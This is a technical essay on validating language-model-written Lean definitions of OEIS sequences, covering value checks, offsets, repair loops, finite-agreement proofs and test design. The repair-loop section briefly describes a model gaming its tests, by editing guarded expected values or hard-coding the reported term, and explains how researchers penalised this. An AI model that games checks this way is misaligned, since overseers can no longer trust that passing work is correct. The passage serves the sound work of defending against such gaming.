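Strict checkers therefore reject these proofs. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) tested language models on open conjectures from the OEIS and accepted a proof only if it used no axioms beyond the standard three (`propext`, `Quot.sound` and `Classical.choice`). A proof by `native_decide` always uses another one. The paper names this extra axiom as `Lean.ofReduceBool`, which covered all native computations. In February, Breitner (2026) had announced in *Heads up* a change that gives each computation its own axiom. A reader who runs Lean's `#print axioms` command on a theorem can now see which computations its proof assumes are correct, but a checker that allows only the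 standard three axioms still rejects the proof.

Another, more practical reason is that external checkers cannot recheck a native computation, because they have no access to the Lean compiler. They can recheck an ordinary kernel proof, which helps guard against bugs like the one found in Lean's kernel in July 2026. According to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), nanoda, an independently written checker, did not have that bug.

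It makes sense to use both methods when translating definitions. Evaluation can screen many candidates on many values, and the candidates that pass can then get kernel proofs for some of those values. The proofs remove the need to trust the compiler, but they don't check the reference values, which are the same for both methods.

Even compiling a candidate carries some risk, because Lean code can run arbitrary programs while it compiles. Xena's post describes putting Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a sandbox before trying to compile it, because AI-generated code could in theory delete files. The same precaution makes sense for a server that compiles thousands of machine-written definitions.

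### The planned pipeline for frontier models

The 25,457 definitions mentioned above came from a search for programs that fit the numbers, and some have drawn criticism for that reason. In January 2026, Moreira and Stubbs described a different pipeline, then in development, that would start from the text. A frontier model (one of the most capable general models) receives the OEIS description, other information from the entry, and examples of existing Sequencelib definitions. It writes a definition in Lean, using feedback from OEIS-LT. The pipeline then evaluates the definition to check it against the known OEIS values. They also planned to guide the translation with a second model, trained to place descriptions and formal definitions with the same meaning close together.

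Based on preliminary results, they thought frontier models might be able to formalize "perhaps as many as 100,000 sequences or more". That would be about a quarter of the OEIS and four times as many as Sequencelib contained.

This pipeline seems to have no published results as of December 2026. Moreira and Stubbs each gave a talk at Rutgers University on April 16. The abstracts, which Sloane (2026) forwarded to an OEIS mailing list in *Talks Thursday about formalizing the OEIS using Lean*, still give the total as "more than 25,000" sequences. They also say that OEIS-LT will become part of a toolchain called AIProver, presumably the system by Jana and colleagues, and that preliminary results from using it on Sequencelib will follow, but they give no figures for those results. In early 2026, Moreira and Stubbs' page in Lean's package index listed only one release of Sequencelib, from December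 2025, before the paper came out.

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published work, though it had a different goal. It used Gemini to formalize 492 open questions from the OEIS and required test lemmas for the first few terms of each sequence.

The estimate of 100,000 is hard to judge without data, but it does not look too high. Many OEIS descriptions are a single line, and current models usually translate short statements faithfully. Entries whose descriptions rely on a cited paper will probably be harder, as will definitions that Lean cannot run.

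### When a correct definition fails

A mismatch shows that the definition and the table disagree. Usually the definition is at fault, but not always.

The most common false alarm is probably a shifted index. Suppose a model defines the n-th odd number as `2 * n - 1`, which is right if one counts from 1. The OEIS entry for the odd numbers, A005408, has offset 0:

| Input | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
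| OEIS | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| `2 * n - 1` | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

An indexing error can make every comparison fail even though the definition lists the right numbers after its junk value at 0. The checking software can detect this by also comparing each table value at n with the definition's outputs at n + 1 and, where possible, n − 1. If either shift matches the whole table, the problem is almost certainly the indexing.

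The shift still needs fixing before anyone uses the definition with facts from the OEIS. With the OEIS indexing, a(0) + a(1) + ... + a(n − 1) = n². With the model's version, the same sum is (n − 1)² for n ≥ 1, so a model that copied the formula from the entry would be trying to prove a false statement.

According to OEIS's *Offsets*, lists of numbers with some property generally start at 1, so that a(1) is the first such number, while functions that make sense at 0 generally start there. Mathlib's `nth` counts from 0 in both cases. Sequencelib's noncomputable definition of the powers of primes therefore needs a handwritten index adjustment. It sets the value at 1 to 1 and starts Mathlib's list of prime powers at input 2. A few sequences start below 0, such as A002206, the numerators of the Gregory coefficients, which has offset −1. The large run skipped 65 such sequences because a Lean function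 on the natural numbers can't take negative inputs.

Sometimes only the first term or two disagree, because the definitions follow different conventions for the smallest inputs. For example, the number of ways to write n as a sum of positive integers, ignoring order, is 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 for n = 0 to 5, where the 1 at n = 0 counts the empty sum. A definition that requires at least one summand gives 0 at n = 0 and agrees everywhere else. Whether this is an error depends on the source text.

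The OEIS *FAQ* advises leaving off the first term or two when looking up a sequence, because people may disagree about where it begins. A value check could do the same, but it would then skip the edge cases, where Lean's conventions cause many genuine errors. It is better to report early mismatches separately and compare them with the entry's wording.

Some differences affect the whole table. *Use of the OEIS*, a page from another library of integer sequences, criticizes the OEIS for leaving out the zeros in many series expansions. For example, the OEIS lists the tangent numbers (A000182) as 1, 2, 16, 272 and so on, from the series tan x = x + 2x³/3! + 16x⁵/5! + ... A definition that takes the series literally gives 0, 1, 0, 2, 0, 16, because every even power has coefficient 0, and shifting the index can't align the two lists. The same page says that its library extends sequences to start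 at index 0 wherever possible, so its offsets often differ from those in the OEIS. A table from one source can therefore produce false alarms for a definition based on the other.

Reference values can also be wrong. The OEIS keeps some published sequences that contain errors, so that people who look them up will find the correct version. The entry *Erroneous version of A000665* reproduces a table of hypergraph counts from a 2014 paper (hypergraphs are networks whose edges can join more than two points). The table gives the sixth term as 2135, and a comment in the entry corrects this to 2136. A correct definition would fail a check against that table. The entry has the keyword "dead", so software can exclude it.

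OEIS's *Erroneous version of A256413* is a similar case from crystallography. Its final term is 826, but a 1998 paper argues for 841. Active OEIS entries also contain errors. In one entry on counting classifications, a contributor added the term 5236990 on December 30, 2009 and corrected it to 5236991 two days later.

The b-files also contained errors. In 2019, OEIS contributors cleaned up b-files that differed seriously from the main entries, a project Fischer documents in *B-file check*. Some files contained terms that were not whole numbers in ordinary notation. Line 6626 of the file for A303570 read "2,5901E+11", a rounded number from a spreadsheet or similar program, and Sloane cut the file to the first 6,625 terms. Such formal errors were rare. Fischer lists 16 files with non-digits or indices out of order, when contributors had supplied about 145,000 files.

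An isolated mismatch far into a table is therefore worth rechecking, but the table is still less likely to be wrong than a new machine-written definition. Many OEIS entries include an independent program for the sequence, which can often show which of the two is wrong. The large run discarded all 2,462 definitions that had any mismatch, without checking further, so it may have lost some correct ones. That loss is reasonable for a project with far more sequences than it can handle.

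Finally, a correct definition may be too slow to evaluate. The textbook definition of the Fibonacci numbers is F(n) = F(n − 1) + F(n − 2). If a program follows it literally and recomputes every value it needs, computing F(100) takes about 10²¹ function calls, or about 36,000 years at a billion calls per second. One of Sequencelib's definitions avoids this with a loop that keeps only the latest values and takes n steps.

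Only three definitions in the large run timed out, but the definitions in that run came from a search that had already tested its programs by running them. Definitions translated from text will probably time out more often, because the clearest way to state something is often a slow way to compute it. A timeout should count as "no result". The software can try smaller inputs, or prompt the model for a faster definition to compare with the original.

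### Using a mismatch to repair the definition

The wrong version of `numDivisors` from earlier, with `n` in place of `n + 1`, gets through the compiler without an error message. A value check gives the model something to work with:

| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Returned | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Every output is exactly 1 too small. Showing a model this pattern is much more useful than only telling it that the definition is incorrect, because the model can then easily infer that the definition doesn't count n as a divisor of itself.

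The check fits into the translation loop without a special server. Lean has a command, `#guard`, that makes compilation fail if a condition is false:

```lean
#guard numDivisors 6 = 4
```

With a few such lines after the definition, a wrong value causes a compiler error, which the agent handles like any other. The agent must not be allowed to edit these lines, or it could remove the error by changing the expected value instead of fixing the definition.

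In *AuXSpec*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used `#guard` this way for program specifications, which are formal descriptions of what a program should output. They took 3,109 problems from the programming site LeetCode and finalized the test cases before any model started writing. For each problem, models wrote a specification and a program in Lean. If either failed, the model received the compiler errors, the failed test cases and comments from language models acting as judges, and could revise its work for up to 18 rounds.

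Only 34.8% of the problems passed every stage at the first attempt. Most of the others passed within two rounds of repair, and 97.7% of all the problems eventually passed. The model also received other feedback, so it is unclear how much of this improvement came from the test cases. Repair may also work differently for mathematical definitions. Still, it seems wasteful to reject a candidate after its first mismatch instead of allowing a limited number of repairs.

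Repair messages should be short. While building a tool to connect language models to the OEIS, Taucher (2025, *Discussion*) found that the models tried to import very large b-files into the conversation. The first few mismatches are usually enough, with a note if the outputs agree after a shift. For a timeout, the message should identify the input that was too slow, so that the model does not change a definition that may be correct.

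A model can also respond to a mismatch by patching only the value it was told about, for example by adding "if n = 6, return 4". When training their own models, Wang and colleagues discouraged this by giving a reward of 0 to any answer that treated the test inputs as special cases or copied the test cases into the program. A "repair" identical to the rejected version also earned 0. During repairs, they let the model change only the faulty part, so that it could not weaken a specification that had already passed. For OEIS sequences, another simple safeguard is to use some terms for feedback and hide others from the model, for instance terms from the b-file, for a final check.

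## What agreement on finitely many values shows

A value check compares a definition with a table, and every table is finite. Suppose an integer-valued function f matches a table at the inputs x₁, ..., xₖ. Then for every integer c, the function

g(n) = f(n) + c(n − x₁)(n − x₂)···(n − xₖ)

matches it too, because one of the factors is 0 at each input in the table. Different values of c give different functions, so infinitely many functions fit any finite table.

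Nobody would write this g by accident, but natural formulas can also agree at several values and then differ. If every pair of n points on a circle is joined by a straight line, and no three lines meet at a point inside the circle, the lines cut the disc into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions for n = 1 to 5. These counts equal 2ⁿ⁻¹, but for n = 6 there are 31 regions, not 32. MathWorld's *Strong Law of Small Numbers* gives the true formula, (n⁴ − 6n³ + 23n² − 18n + 24)/24. The mathematician Richard Guy explained such misleading patterns by saying "There aren't enough small numbers to meet the many demands made of them," and published 75 examples.

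### A misread totient

Euler's totient φ(n) counts the numbers from 1 to n that share no factor with n apart from 1. For n = 6 these are 1 and 5, so φ(6) = 2. Suppose a translator takes "shares no factor with n" to mean "does not divide n", and makes an exception for 1, which divides everything but clearly belongs in the count. Here are the correct definition and the misreading:

```lean
def totient (n : ℕ) : ℕ :=
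  ((Finset.Icc 1 n).filter (fun k => Nat.Coprime k n)).card

def misreadTotient (n : ℕ) : ℕ :=
  ((Finset.Icc 1 n).filter (fun k => k = 1 ∨ ¬ k ∣ n)).card
```

`Finset.Icc 1 n` is the set of numbers from 1 to n, and `Nat.Coprime k n` means that k and n share no factor greater than 1. The misreading counts 1 and the numbers up to n that do not divide n, so it returns n − d(n) + 1, where d(n) is the number of divisors of n. The table also includes a mistranslation that counts only up to n − 1.

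| n | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ(n) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| n − d(n) + 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Count to n − 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

The misreading matches the totient for n = 1 to 5. It fails at 6 because 4 does not divide 6 but shares the factor 2 with it. OEIS's *A045763* counts the numbers below n that neither divide n nor are coprime to it. Its formula, n + 1 − d(n) − φ(n), is the difference between the two definitions' values, and it is zero only when n is 1, 4 or a prime. The misreading is therefore wrong at 73 of the first 100 inputs.

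Testing at primes never exposes the misreading, though. A prime p has two divisors, so the misreading gives p − 2 + 1 = p − 1, which is the correct value. The misreading therefore satisfies the standard fact that φ(p) = p − 1 for every prime p, which is a tempting test lemma because it covers infinitely many inputs. The single test φ(6) = 2 is enough to reject the misreading.

Counting only up to n − 1 has the opposite profile. For n ≥ 2 it makes no difference, since n shares the factor n with itself and would not count anyway. At n = 1 there is nothing left to count, so the result is 0 instead of 1. No other input reveals the error. (Mathlib's own `Nat.totient` also stops at n − 1, but it starts at 0, and 0 is coprime to 1, so it returns 1 there.)

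### Sequences that agree for a very long time

Some pairs of sequences agree for much longer than any table in the OEIS.

| Pair | First disagreement |
|---|---|
| Pisot sequence from 10 and 219, and a linear recurrence | n = 1,403 |
| A010918 and A019484 | n = 11,056 |
| Pisot sequence from 30 and 989, and a linear recurrence | n = 15,889 |
| A078608 and 2n/log 2 rounded down | n = 777,451,915,729,368 |

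For n ≥ 2, OEIS sequence A078608 gives the smallest positive integer x for which 2xⁿ > (x + 2)ⁿ, which equals 2/(2^(1/n) − 1) rounded up. A program that compared these values with the simpler formula 2n/log 2, rounded down, at a billion inputs per second would take nine days to reach the first difference.

The reason is in OEIS's *A129935*, which lists the exceptions. For large n, 2/(2^(1/n) − 1) is 2n/log 2 − 1 plus a remainder of roughly 0.12/n. Without the remainder, the formulas would always agree, because rounding a non-integer down gives the same result as subtracting 1 and rounding up. They differ only when the remainder, which shrinks as n grows, carries the number past an integer. ThatsMaths' *A Remarkable Pair of Sequences* (2017) describes two quantities that keep getting closer but occasionally fall on opposite sides of an integer. A 2002 paper wrongly put the first exception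 at 6,847,196,937 because of faulty high-precision arithmetic.

A Pisot sequence starts with two whole numbers. Each later term is the square of the previous term, divided by the term before that and rounded to the nearest integer. Many of these sequences appear to satisfy a linear recurrence, where each term is a fixed combination of the terms just before it. Ekhad, Sloane and Zeilberger (2016), in *Automated Proofs (or Disproofs) of Linear Recurrences Satisfied by Pisot Sequences*, worked out why some of the recurrences eventually fail. For the sequence that starts 30, 989, the recurrence gives the right term as long as 0.275 × 1.0000376ⁿ stays below ½. This quantity grows so slowly that it takes 15,889 steps to exceed ½.

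For the Pisot sequence that starts 4, 7, the corresponding quantity shrinks by about a quarter with each step. A conjectured recurrence for that sequence had held for n up to 50,000, and the three authors proved that it holds for all n. The numerical evidence for the two recurrences looked much the same, with thousands of matches and no failures, but they differed in the size of one root of a polynomial.

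The terms of A010918 are rounded differently. According to its OEIS entry, the sequence first differs from A019484 by 1, in a number with 9,270 digits.

Pairs of different sequences that agree for many terms seem to be rare. The OEIS index lists only twelve under "sequences which agree for a long time but are different". The list contains only pairs that somebody noticed, so there must be more, but a model that misreads a description is unlikely to produce a sequence that forms such a pair with the intended one.

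A more realistic danger is a formula that is nearly right. Perry (2002), in *A078609*, gives the smallest x for which 2xⁿ is greater than (x + 3)ⁿ. The entry says that 3n/log 2 − ½, rounded down, is correct "for most n", and that the first exceptions are n = 32 and n = 52,113. A model that copied the formula without the warning would get 137 instead of 138 at n = 32. The entry lists values for n = 2 to 58, so comparing all of them would catch the error, but comparing only the first 30 would miss it.

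### Random tests and first terms

Suppose a definition is wrong on a fraction e of the inputs. A test at a random input passes with probability 1 − e, so n independent random tests all pass with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. For e = 0.03 and n = 100, this probability is about 5%.

| Share of wrong values | 10 tests | 100 tests | 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 0.0002% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 3% | 74% | 5% | almost 0 |
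| 0.22% | 98% | 80% | 11% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The top row shows the misread totient on the numbers up to 100. The bottom row shows a single wrong value in a table of 10,000, as with the totient that counts only to n − 1. The 0.22% comes from an old mistake about primes. If p is prime, then p divides 2ᵖ − 2, so one might define a prime as any n > 1 that divides 2ⁿ − 2. This definition is correct up to 340 but accepts 341 = 11 × 31. Up to 10,000 it accepts 22 composite numbers, and a hundred random tests would probably miss all of them.

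If a definition passes 100 randomly chosen tests, that is good evidence that it is wrong on less than about 3% of the inputs, but it cannot show that the definition is right on all of them. Dana Angluin, who studied how programs can learn concepts from examples, distinguishes exact identification, where the answer must be exactly right, from probabilistic identification. Random testing can provide only probabilistic identification.

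The bound also covers only the inputs that the sample is drawn from. When Moreira and Stubbs sampled 100 terms from each b-file, the bound applied to the b-file's range and not to the infinitely many inputs beyond it. It also holds only if the candidate was final before the draw. If a model has already used the same tests to repair its definition, passing them is much weaker evidence. Even at the 5% level, a pipeline that handles many candidates can accept many wrong ones. Of 1,000 definitions that are each wrong on 3% of the inputs, about 48 would pass 100 random tests.

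The first terms of a sequence are not a random sample. The misread totient is correct only for 1, 4 and primes, so it passes all five tests on the numbers 1 to 5. It would pass five tests on random numbers between 1 and 100 only about once in 700 attempts. Small inputs have too little structure to expose some errors. The smallest number with two different prime factors is 6, and the smallest with three is 30. Every group with at most five elements is commutative, so a definition that counts only commutative groups agrees with the count of all groups for sizes 1 to 5 (1, 1, 1, 2, 1) and fails at 6.

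First terms have the great advantage of including the edge cases. A random sample of 100 from a table of 10,000 misses n = 1 99% of the time. Using both, as Moreira and Stubbs did, is considerably better than using either alone.

### When finitely many values are enough

Finite agreement can be a proof if one already knows that both functions belong to a sufficiently restricted class.

**Polynomials.** Let f and g be polynomials of degree at most d that agree at d + 1 different inputs. Their difference f − g has degree at most d and is 0 at those inputs. A nonzero polynomial of degree at most d has at most d roots, so f − g is 0 everywhere. Five values are therefore enough to identify the formula for regions in a circle if it is known to be a polynomial of degree at most 4. The first five values alone do not rule out 2ⁿ⁻¹, which is not a polynomial.

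**Linear recurrences with constant coefficients.** In a recurrence of order d, each term is a fixed linear combination of the d terms before it. The Fibonacci numbers have order 2. Doron Zeilberger's *The C-finite Ansatz* (2011) points out that d coefficients and d starting values, 2d numbers in all, describe such a sequence completely. If two sequences satisfy recurrences of order at most d, possibly different ones, and their first 2d terms agree, then all their terms agree.

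To prove this, let N be the operation that shifts a sequence by one place, so that Na has the terms a(1), a(2), a(3) and so on. A recurrence for a then has the form A(N)a = 0, where A is a polynomial of degree at most d with leading coefficient 1. For the Fibonacci numbers, A(N) = N² − N − 1. Let B(N)b = 0 be the recurrence for b. Because the coefficients are constant, A(N) and B(N) can be applied in either order, which gives

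A(N)B(N)(a − b) = B(N)A(N)a − A(N)B(N)b = 0.

The product A(N)B(N) has degree at most 2d and leading coefficient 1, so a − b satisfies a recurrence that computes each term from at most 2d earlier ones. If the first 2d terms of a − b are 0, all later terms are 0.

One term fewer is not always enough. The Fibonacci numbers start 0, 1, 1, 2, and the sequence 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, ... agrees with them on the first three terms but differs from the fourth on. It also satisfies a recurrence of order 2, since each term is 1 times the previous one plus 0 times the one before that.

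One can sometimes bound the order of a recurrence without knowing the recurrence itself. Take the strings of n zeros and ones in which no two ones are adjacent. Which digits can come next depends only on the last digit, so there are two states, and the counts satisfy a recurrence of order at most 2. *An Experimental Mathematics Approach to Several Combinatorial Problems* (2020) describes the general method, which guarantees a recurrence in many counting problems with finitely many states. One can also bound the order for a sequence built from others. In *Ansatz in a Nutshell* (2022), a sequence has a recurrence of order 4, so its square has one of order at most 4 × 4 = 16. Checking a conjectured identity for the square at n = 0 to 15 then proves it for every n.

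The bound must hold for the sequence the Lean code computes as well as for the sequence in the text. If the translation might be wrong, someone has to prove that the translated definition satisfies a recurrence of order at most d before agreement on the 2d values proves that the two sequences are equal. Many OEIS sequences, including the totient and the divisor counts, belong to neither class.

The proof also fails if the coefficients may depend on n, as they do in the recurrence n! = n · (n − 1)!. In the recurrence (n − 1000)a(n) = (n − 1000)a(n − 1), for example, both sides are 0 at n = 1000 whatever a(1000) is. The all-zero sequence satisfies this recurrence, and so does the sequence that is 0 up to n = 999 and 1 from then on. Ekhad, Yang and Zeilberger (2017), in *Automated Proofs of Many Conjectured Recurrences in the OEIS*, give an example where this problem first occurs at 10^1,000,000.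 They consider such a case extremely unlikely in practice. When a routine proof is known to exist, they would be happy to check the first 300 cases and skip the proof.

### From agreement to correctness

Most translated definitions come with no such guarantee, but people reasonably trust them more after they pass a value check. The argument has three premises: the candidate came from reading the text, typical misreadings change many values, and the tests include some of the inputs where the values change. If all three hold, a misread definition would probably have failed the check.

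The check is more useful when fewer unfaithful translations pass it. Suppose, for illustration, that a model translates 100 definitions, 80 of them faithfully, and that all 80 pass. If 5% of the 20 unfaithful translations also pass, then 80 of the 81 passing translations are faithful, or 99%. If half of the unfaithful ones pass, the faithful share drops to 89%. If all of them pass, it is 80%, the same as without the check.

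**The candidate came from reading the text.** This premise fails for candidates built from the values, which all pass whether or not they are faithful. It can also partly fail when a language model starts from the text. The OEIS is public, so the model may have memorized the values and adjust its definition to fit them, and a repair loop gives it some of the values directly. The model may also copy a formula or program from the entry instead of translating the description. Hiding some terms until the final check helps less if the model has memorized them.

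**Typical misreadings change many values.** For example, the misread totient is wrong at every composite number above 4, and leaving the `+ 1` out of `numDivisors` changes every value. But Lean's arithmetic produces many errors that affect only a few inputs. At n = 0, the formula (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 gives 1 on paper but 0 in Lean's natural numbers, because both subtractions stop at 0, while every other value is correct. The static checkers by Ammanamanchi and colleagues help here because they don't depend on test inputs. They report a risky operation only if they cannot prove that the dangerous case never occurs.

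Experiments with random changes to programs can make this premise look safer than it is. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark of real software problems, Lean specifications rejected 8,613 of 8,637 programs with small random changes. *SWE-Proof* describes deliberately chosen wrong programs as a tighter check. A random change usually damages a program badly, while a capable model's misreading is likely to make sense and give the right answer in familiar cases.

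**The tests reach those inputs.** When an entry has thousands of terms, this mostly depends on choosing the right ones, but an entry with only six may have none that test some parts of the definition. *A Trust Ledger and an Execution Check for CPG-Based C-to-Lean 4 Autoformalization* (2026), which covers translating C programs into Lean, reports four defects that all its levels of checking had missed. It recommends running at least one test for each family of language constructs. The equivalent for a mathematical definition would be at least one input for each condition, exception and case in the text.

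### How to choose the inputs

Bergadano and Gunetti's *Testing by Means of Inductive Program Learning* gives two definitions from software testing that go back to Timothy Budd and Dana Angluin. A set of tests is reliable if a program that passes them all must be correct. Usually, nobody can show that a set is reliable without already knowing where the program might be wrong. A set of tests is adequate relative to a list of alternative programs if it distinguishes the tested program from every alternative that behaves differently. If the list contains a correct program, adequate tests are also reliable.

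For a definition, the alternatives are the plausible ways to read the text. Four inputs are enough to separate the totient from four wrong versions:

| Input | Correct value | Wrong version | Its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Count only to n − 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | Multiply p − 1 over the primes p that divide n | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | Count 1 and the numbers that do not divide n | 3 |
| 30 | 8 | Subtract the multiples of each prime factor, add back those of each pair, and stop | 9 |

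The last version omits the further correction needed for numbers with three distinct prime factors. It gives the right value for every n from 1 to 29, so a check against a table of 25 terms would not reveal the error.

Bergadano and Gunetti also describe a way to find such inputs automatically. Their program looks for an alternative that agrees with the candidate on all the tests so far, and then for an input where the two differ. It adds that input to the tests and repeats until no different alternative remains. The method builds on Elaine Weyuker's 1983 proposal that tests are adequate if one could infer the right program from their results alone. By that standard the first five values of the totient are inadequate, since n − d(n) + 1 gives the same five values.

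Mutation testing creates the alternatives by making small changes to the candidate, such as replacing + with − or "and" with "or". A test "kills" one of these mutants if it gives a different result for the mutant than for the candidate. A surviving mutant usually means that the tests are too weak. For `totient`, replacing `Finset.Icc 1 n` with `Finset.Icc 1 (n - 1)` produces a mutant that only n = 1 can kill, so the method leads directly to that edge case. But some mutants survive because they are not really different from the candidate, and no program can recognize all of these. For example, if `numDivisors` counts from 1 instead of 0, the result stays the same for every positive input, because 0 divides only itself.

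*Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, 1980) states the two assumptions behind the method. The competent programmer hypothesis is that a program is either correct or close to a correct one. The coupling effect is that tests that catch simple errors also catch complicated ones.

Budd and colleagues proved that the coupling effect holds for some simple kinds of program. One is the decision table, a list of rules that each give the actions to take for a pattern of "yes", "no" and "don't care" answers. If tests catch every mutant that changes one "don't care" to "yes" or "no", they catch every other wrong table with the same conditions and actions. This takes at most two tests per entry, even though the number of possible inputs doubles with each condition. The proof requires every rule to have a different set of actions. Without that requirement,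 they found two tables that behave differently but agree on eight tests that catch all the mutants.

For translated definitions, the competent programmer hypothesis is plausible only if "close" means close in meaning. A simple misreading can turn `Nat.Coprime k n` into `k = 1 ∨ ¬ k ∣ n`, but swapping symbols is unlikely to. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) argues that only mutants resembling real bugs are informative about a set of tests. Recent systems therefore have language models write some of the mutants. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) starts with mechanical changes, up to five per task, and uses a model when these are not enough. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) uses models to write mutants that pass a small set of existing tests, then runs a much larger set to confirm that the mutants are wrong.

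The same approach would suit mathematical definitions. One could give a model the text and the first few values, ask it for misreadings of the text that still match those values, and then look for inputs where the misreadings differ from the candidate. The correct value at each of those inputs must come from the OEIS table, because the candidate may itself be a misreading. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) notes that killing a mutant shows only that the tests reject at least one wrong output.

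For a typical OEIS sequence, a sensible set of inputs would include the smallest allowed values, at least one input for each part of the definition, inputs that expose likely misreadings, and a random sample from the b-file to catch errors nobody anticipated. Running a few deliberately wrong definitions through the same software is also worthwhile. In the C-to-Lean project, one check reported zero because it had stored an empty input and kept reusing it. A check with that kind of bug could pass every definition, and seeing a deliberately wrong one pass would reveal the bug immediately.

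## Definitions fitted to the reference values

A value check tests a definition only if the definition could have failed it. Suppose a program searches for formulas that produce 1, 3, 7, 61 and discards the rest. Any formula it returns will match those four values, whether or not it defines the sequence that OEIS describes, so checking them again adds nothing. A fifth value that the search did not use would test the formula. More than 25,000 Lean definitions of OEIS sequences came from a search of this kind, so it matters how many of them have been checked against values the search did not use.

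### A search without the descriptions

Gauthier and Urban (2022), in *Learning Program Synthesis for Integer Sequences from Scratch*, describe software that looks for short programs using only the terms of each sequence. The programming language is tiny. It has the numbers 0, 1 and 2, two variables, basic arithmetic, a conditional, two kinds of loop, and an operator that lists the numbers with a given property. The software starts with random programs and repeats three steps:

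1. It picks 160 sequences at random and spends ten minutes on each, building programs one symbol at a time. A neural network that receives the first 16 terms guides the choice of symbols.
2. It runs the programs and compares their outputs with the whole OEIS. A program counts as a solution if it matches every listed term of some sequence, even one that the search was not aiming at. If several programs match, the software keeps the shortest.
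3. It trains the network on the solutions.

The random programs solved 993 sequences. One round of training raised the total to 9,431, and after 25 rounds it was 27,987, about 8% of the OEIS in March 2022.

Some of these programs are correct for reasons that the description does not mention. For the primes, the search produced the formula ((x · x!) mod (x + 1)) mod 2, which Gauthier and Urban proved is 1 if x + 1 is prime and 0 otherwise. If x + 1 is prime, Wilson's theorem says that x! leaves the same remainder as −1 when divided by x + 1. So does x, so their product leaves remainder 1. If x + 1 is composite, it divides x · x! and the remainder is 0, except when x + 1 is 4. In that case the remainder is 2, which the final "mod 2" turns into 0.

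They proved only a few programs correct by hand. For a broader test, they took the 12,639 programs whose sequences had at least 100 further terms in a b-file. More than 92% matched all 100, which is impressive for a method that works from numbers alone. The rest, fewer than 8%, had matched every listed term but failed this test.

### A logarithm made of Fibonacci numbers

OEIS sequence A000195 is the natural logarithm of n, rounded down: 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 and so on. The program that the search found for it has 25 symbols and does not compute a logarithm. It counts how many of the Fibonacci numbers 2, 3, 5, 8, ... are at most n, halves the count and rounds down. Gauthier and Urban left open whether this is correct. One can settle the question by working out where each function first reaches a given value:

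| Value | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm rounded down | 3 | 8 | 21 | 55 | 149 | 404 |
| Program from the search | 3 | 8 | 21 | 55 | 144 | 377 |

The program first fails at n = 144, where it returns 5. The logarithm of 144 is about 4.97, so the correct value, rounded down, is 4. The two rows match at first because taking every second Fibonacci number multiplies n by about 2.618 at each step, and the logarithm goes up by 1 when n is multiplied by e, about 2.718. The difference is too small to change the rounded values for the first four steps.

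Testing on held-out values easily catches this error. The program is wrong at 46 of the first 1,000 inputs, so 100 random tests in that range would miss the error less than 1% of the time.

For some sequences no further values are available. A046859 has only four listed terms, 1, 3, 7 and 61. They are the values A(n, n) of the Ackermann function, a standard example of extremely fast growth. Here is that function in Lean, followed by the program from the search, rewritten with Mathlib's Fibonacci function `Nat.fib`:

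```lean
def ackermann : ℕ → ℕ → ℕ
  | 0, n => n + 1
  | m + 1, 0 => ackermann m 1
  | m + 1, n + 1 => ackermann m (ackermann (m + 1) n)

def fitted : ℕ → ℕ
  | 0 => 1
  | n + 1 => 2 * Nat.fib (fitted n + 2) - fitted n
```

The second definition gives 61 after 7, for example, because the ninth Fibonacci number is 34 and 2 · 34 − 7 = 61. Its next value is 13,114,940,639,623, but the correct one is 2^(2^(2^65536)) − 3, which is too long to write in any table. Gauthier and Urban knew this program was wrong. It is primitive recursive, and the Ackermann function is not. Primitive recursive roughly means that the number of passes through each loop is fixed before the loop starts.

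Comparing the length of a program with the length of its table gives some warning that a match may be due to chance. In the language used by the search, the program for A046859 has 13 symbols and reproduces only five digits, so it is unsurprising that some program of that length fits. The program for the Fibonacci numbers has 8 symbols, and the first 40 terms contain 170 digits, so a chance match is very unlikely. The logarithm's table gives less protection than its length suggests, because its terms repeat so much that four numbers (3, 8, 21 and 55) determine every value up to n = 148.

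### What the Sequencelib run kept and rejected

In their bulk run, Moreira and Stubbs translated the 27,987 programs into Lean and checked them against the listed terms and the sampled b-file terms.

| Outcome | Sequences |
|---|---|
| Kept | 25,457 |
| Rejected for wrong values | 2,462 |
| Skipped because of a negative offset | 65 |
| Timed out | 3 |
| Total | 27,987 |

These figures are from the paper's table and add up exactly, leaving out 2,530 sequences. The paper's text gives that number as 2,520 in one sentence and 2,540 in the next.

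Every program had matched the listed terms when the search found it, so the rejections must come mainly from b-file terms beyond the list. The OEIS may also have extended or corrected some lists since 2022, and the translation into Lean may have introduced a few errors. The rejected definitions make up 8.8% of the 27,919 that the run compared, which is close to the failure rate in Gauthier and Urban's own test.

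The strength of the evidence for the 25,457 definitions that passed depends on their b-files. If a b-file goes well beyond the listed terms, the definition passed a real test. The search had settled on one program per sequence without using the extra terms, so the bound for random tests applies. (If Moreira and Stubbs had instead tried a hundred programs per sequence until one matched, the b-file terms would have become part of the search.) But many b-files only repeat the listed terms. For those sequences, the run compared each program with the values used to find it, so a pass was almost guaranteed.

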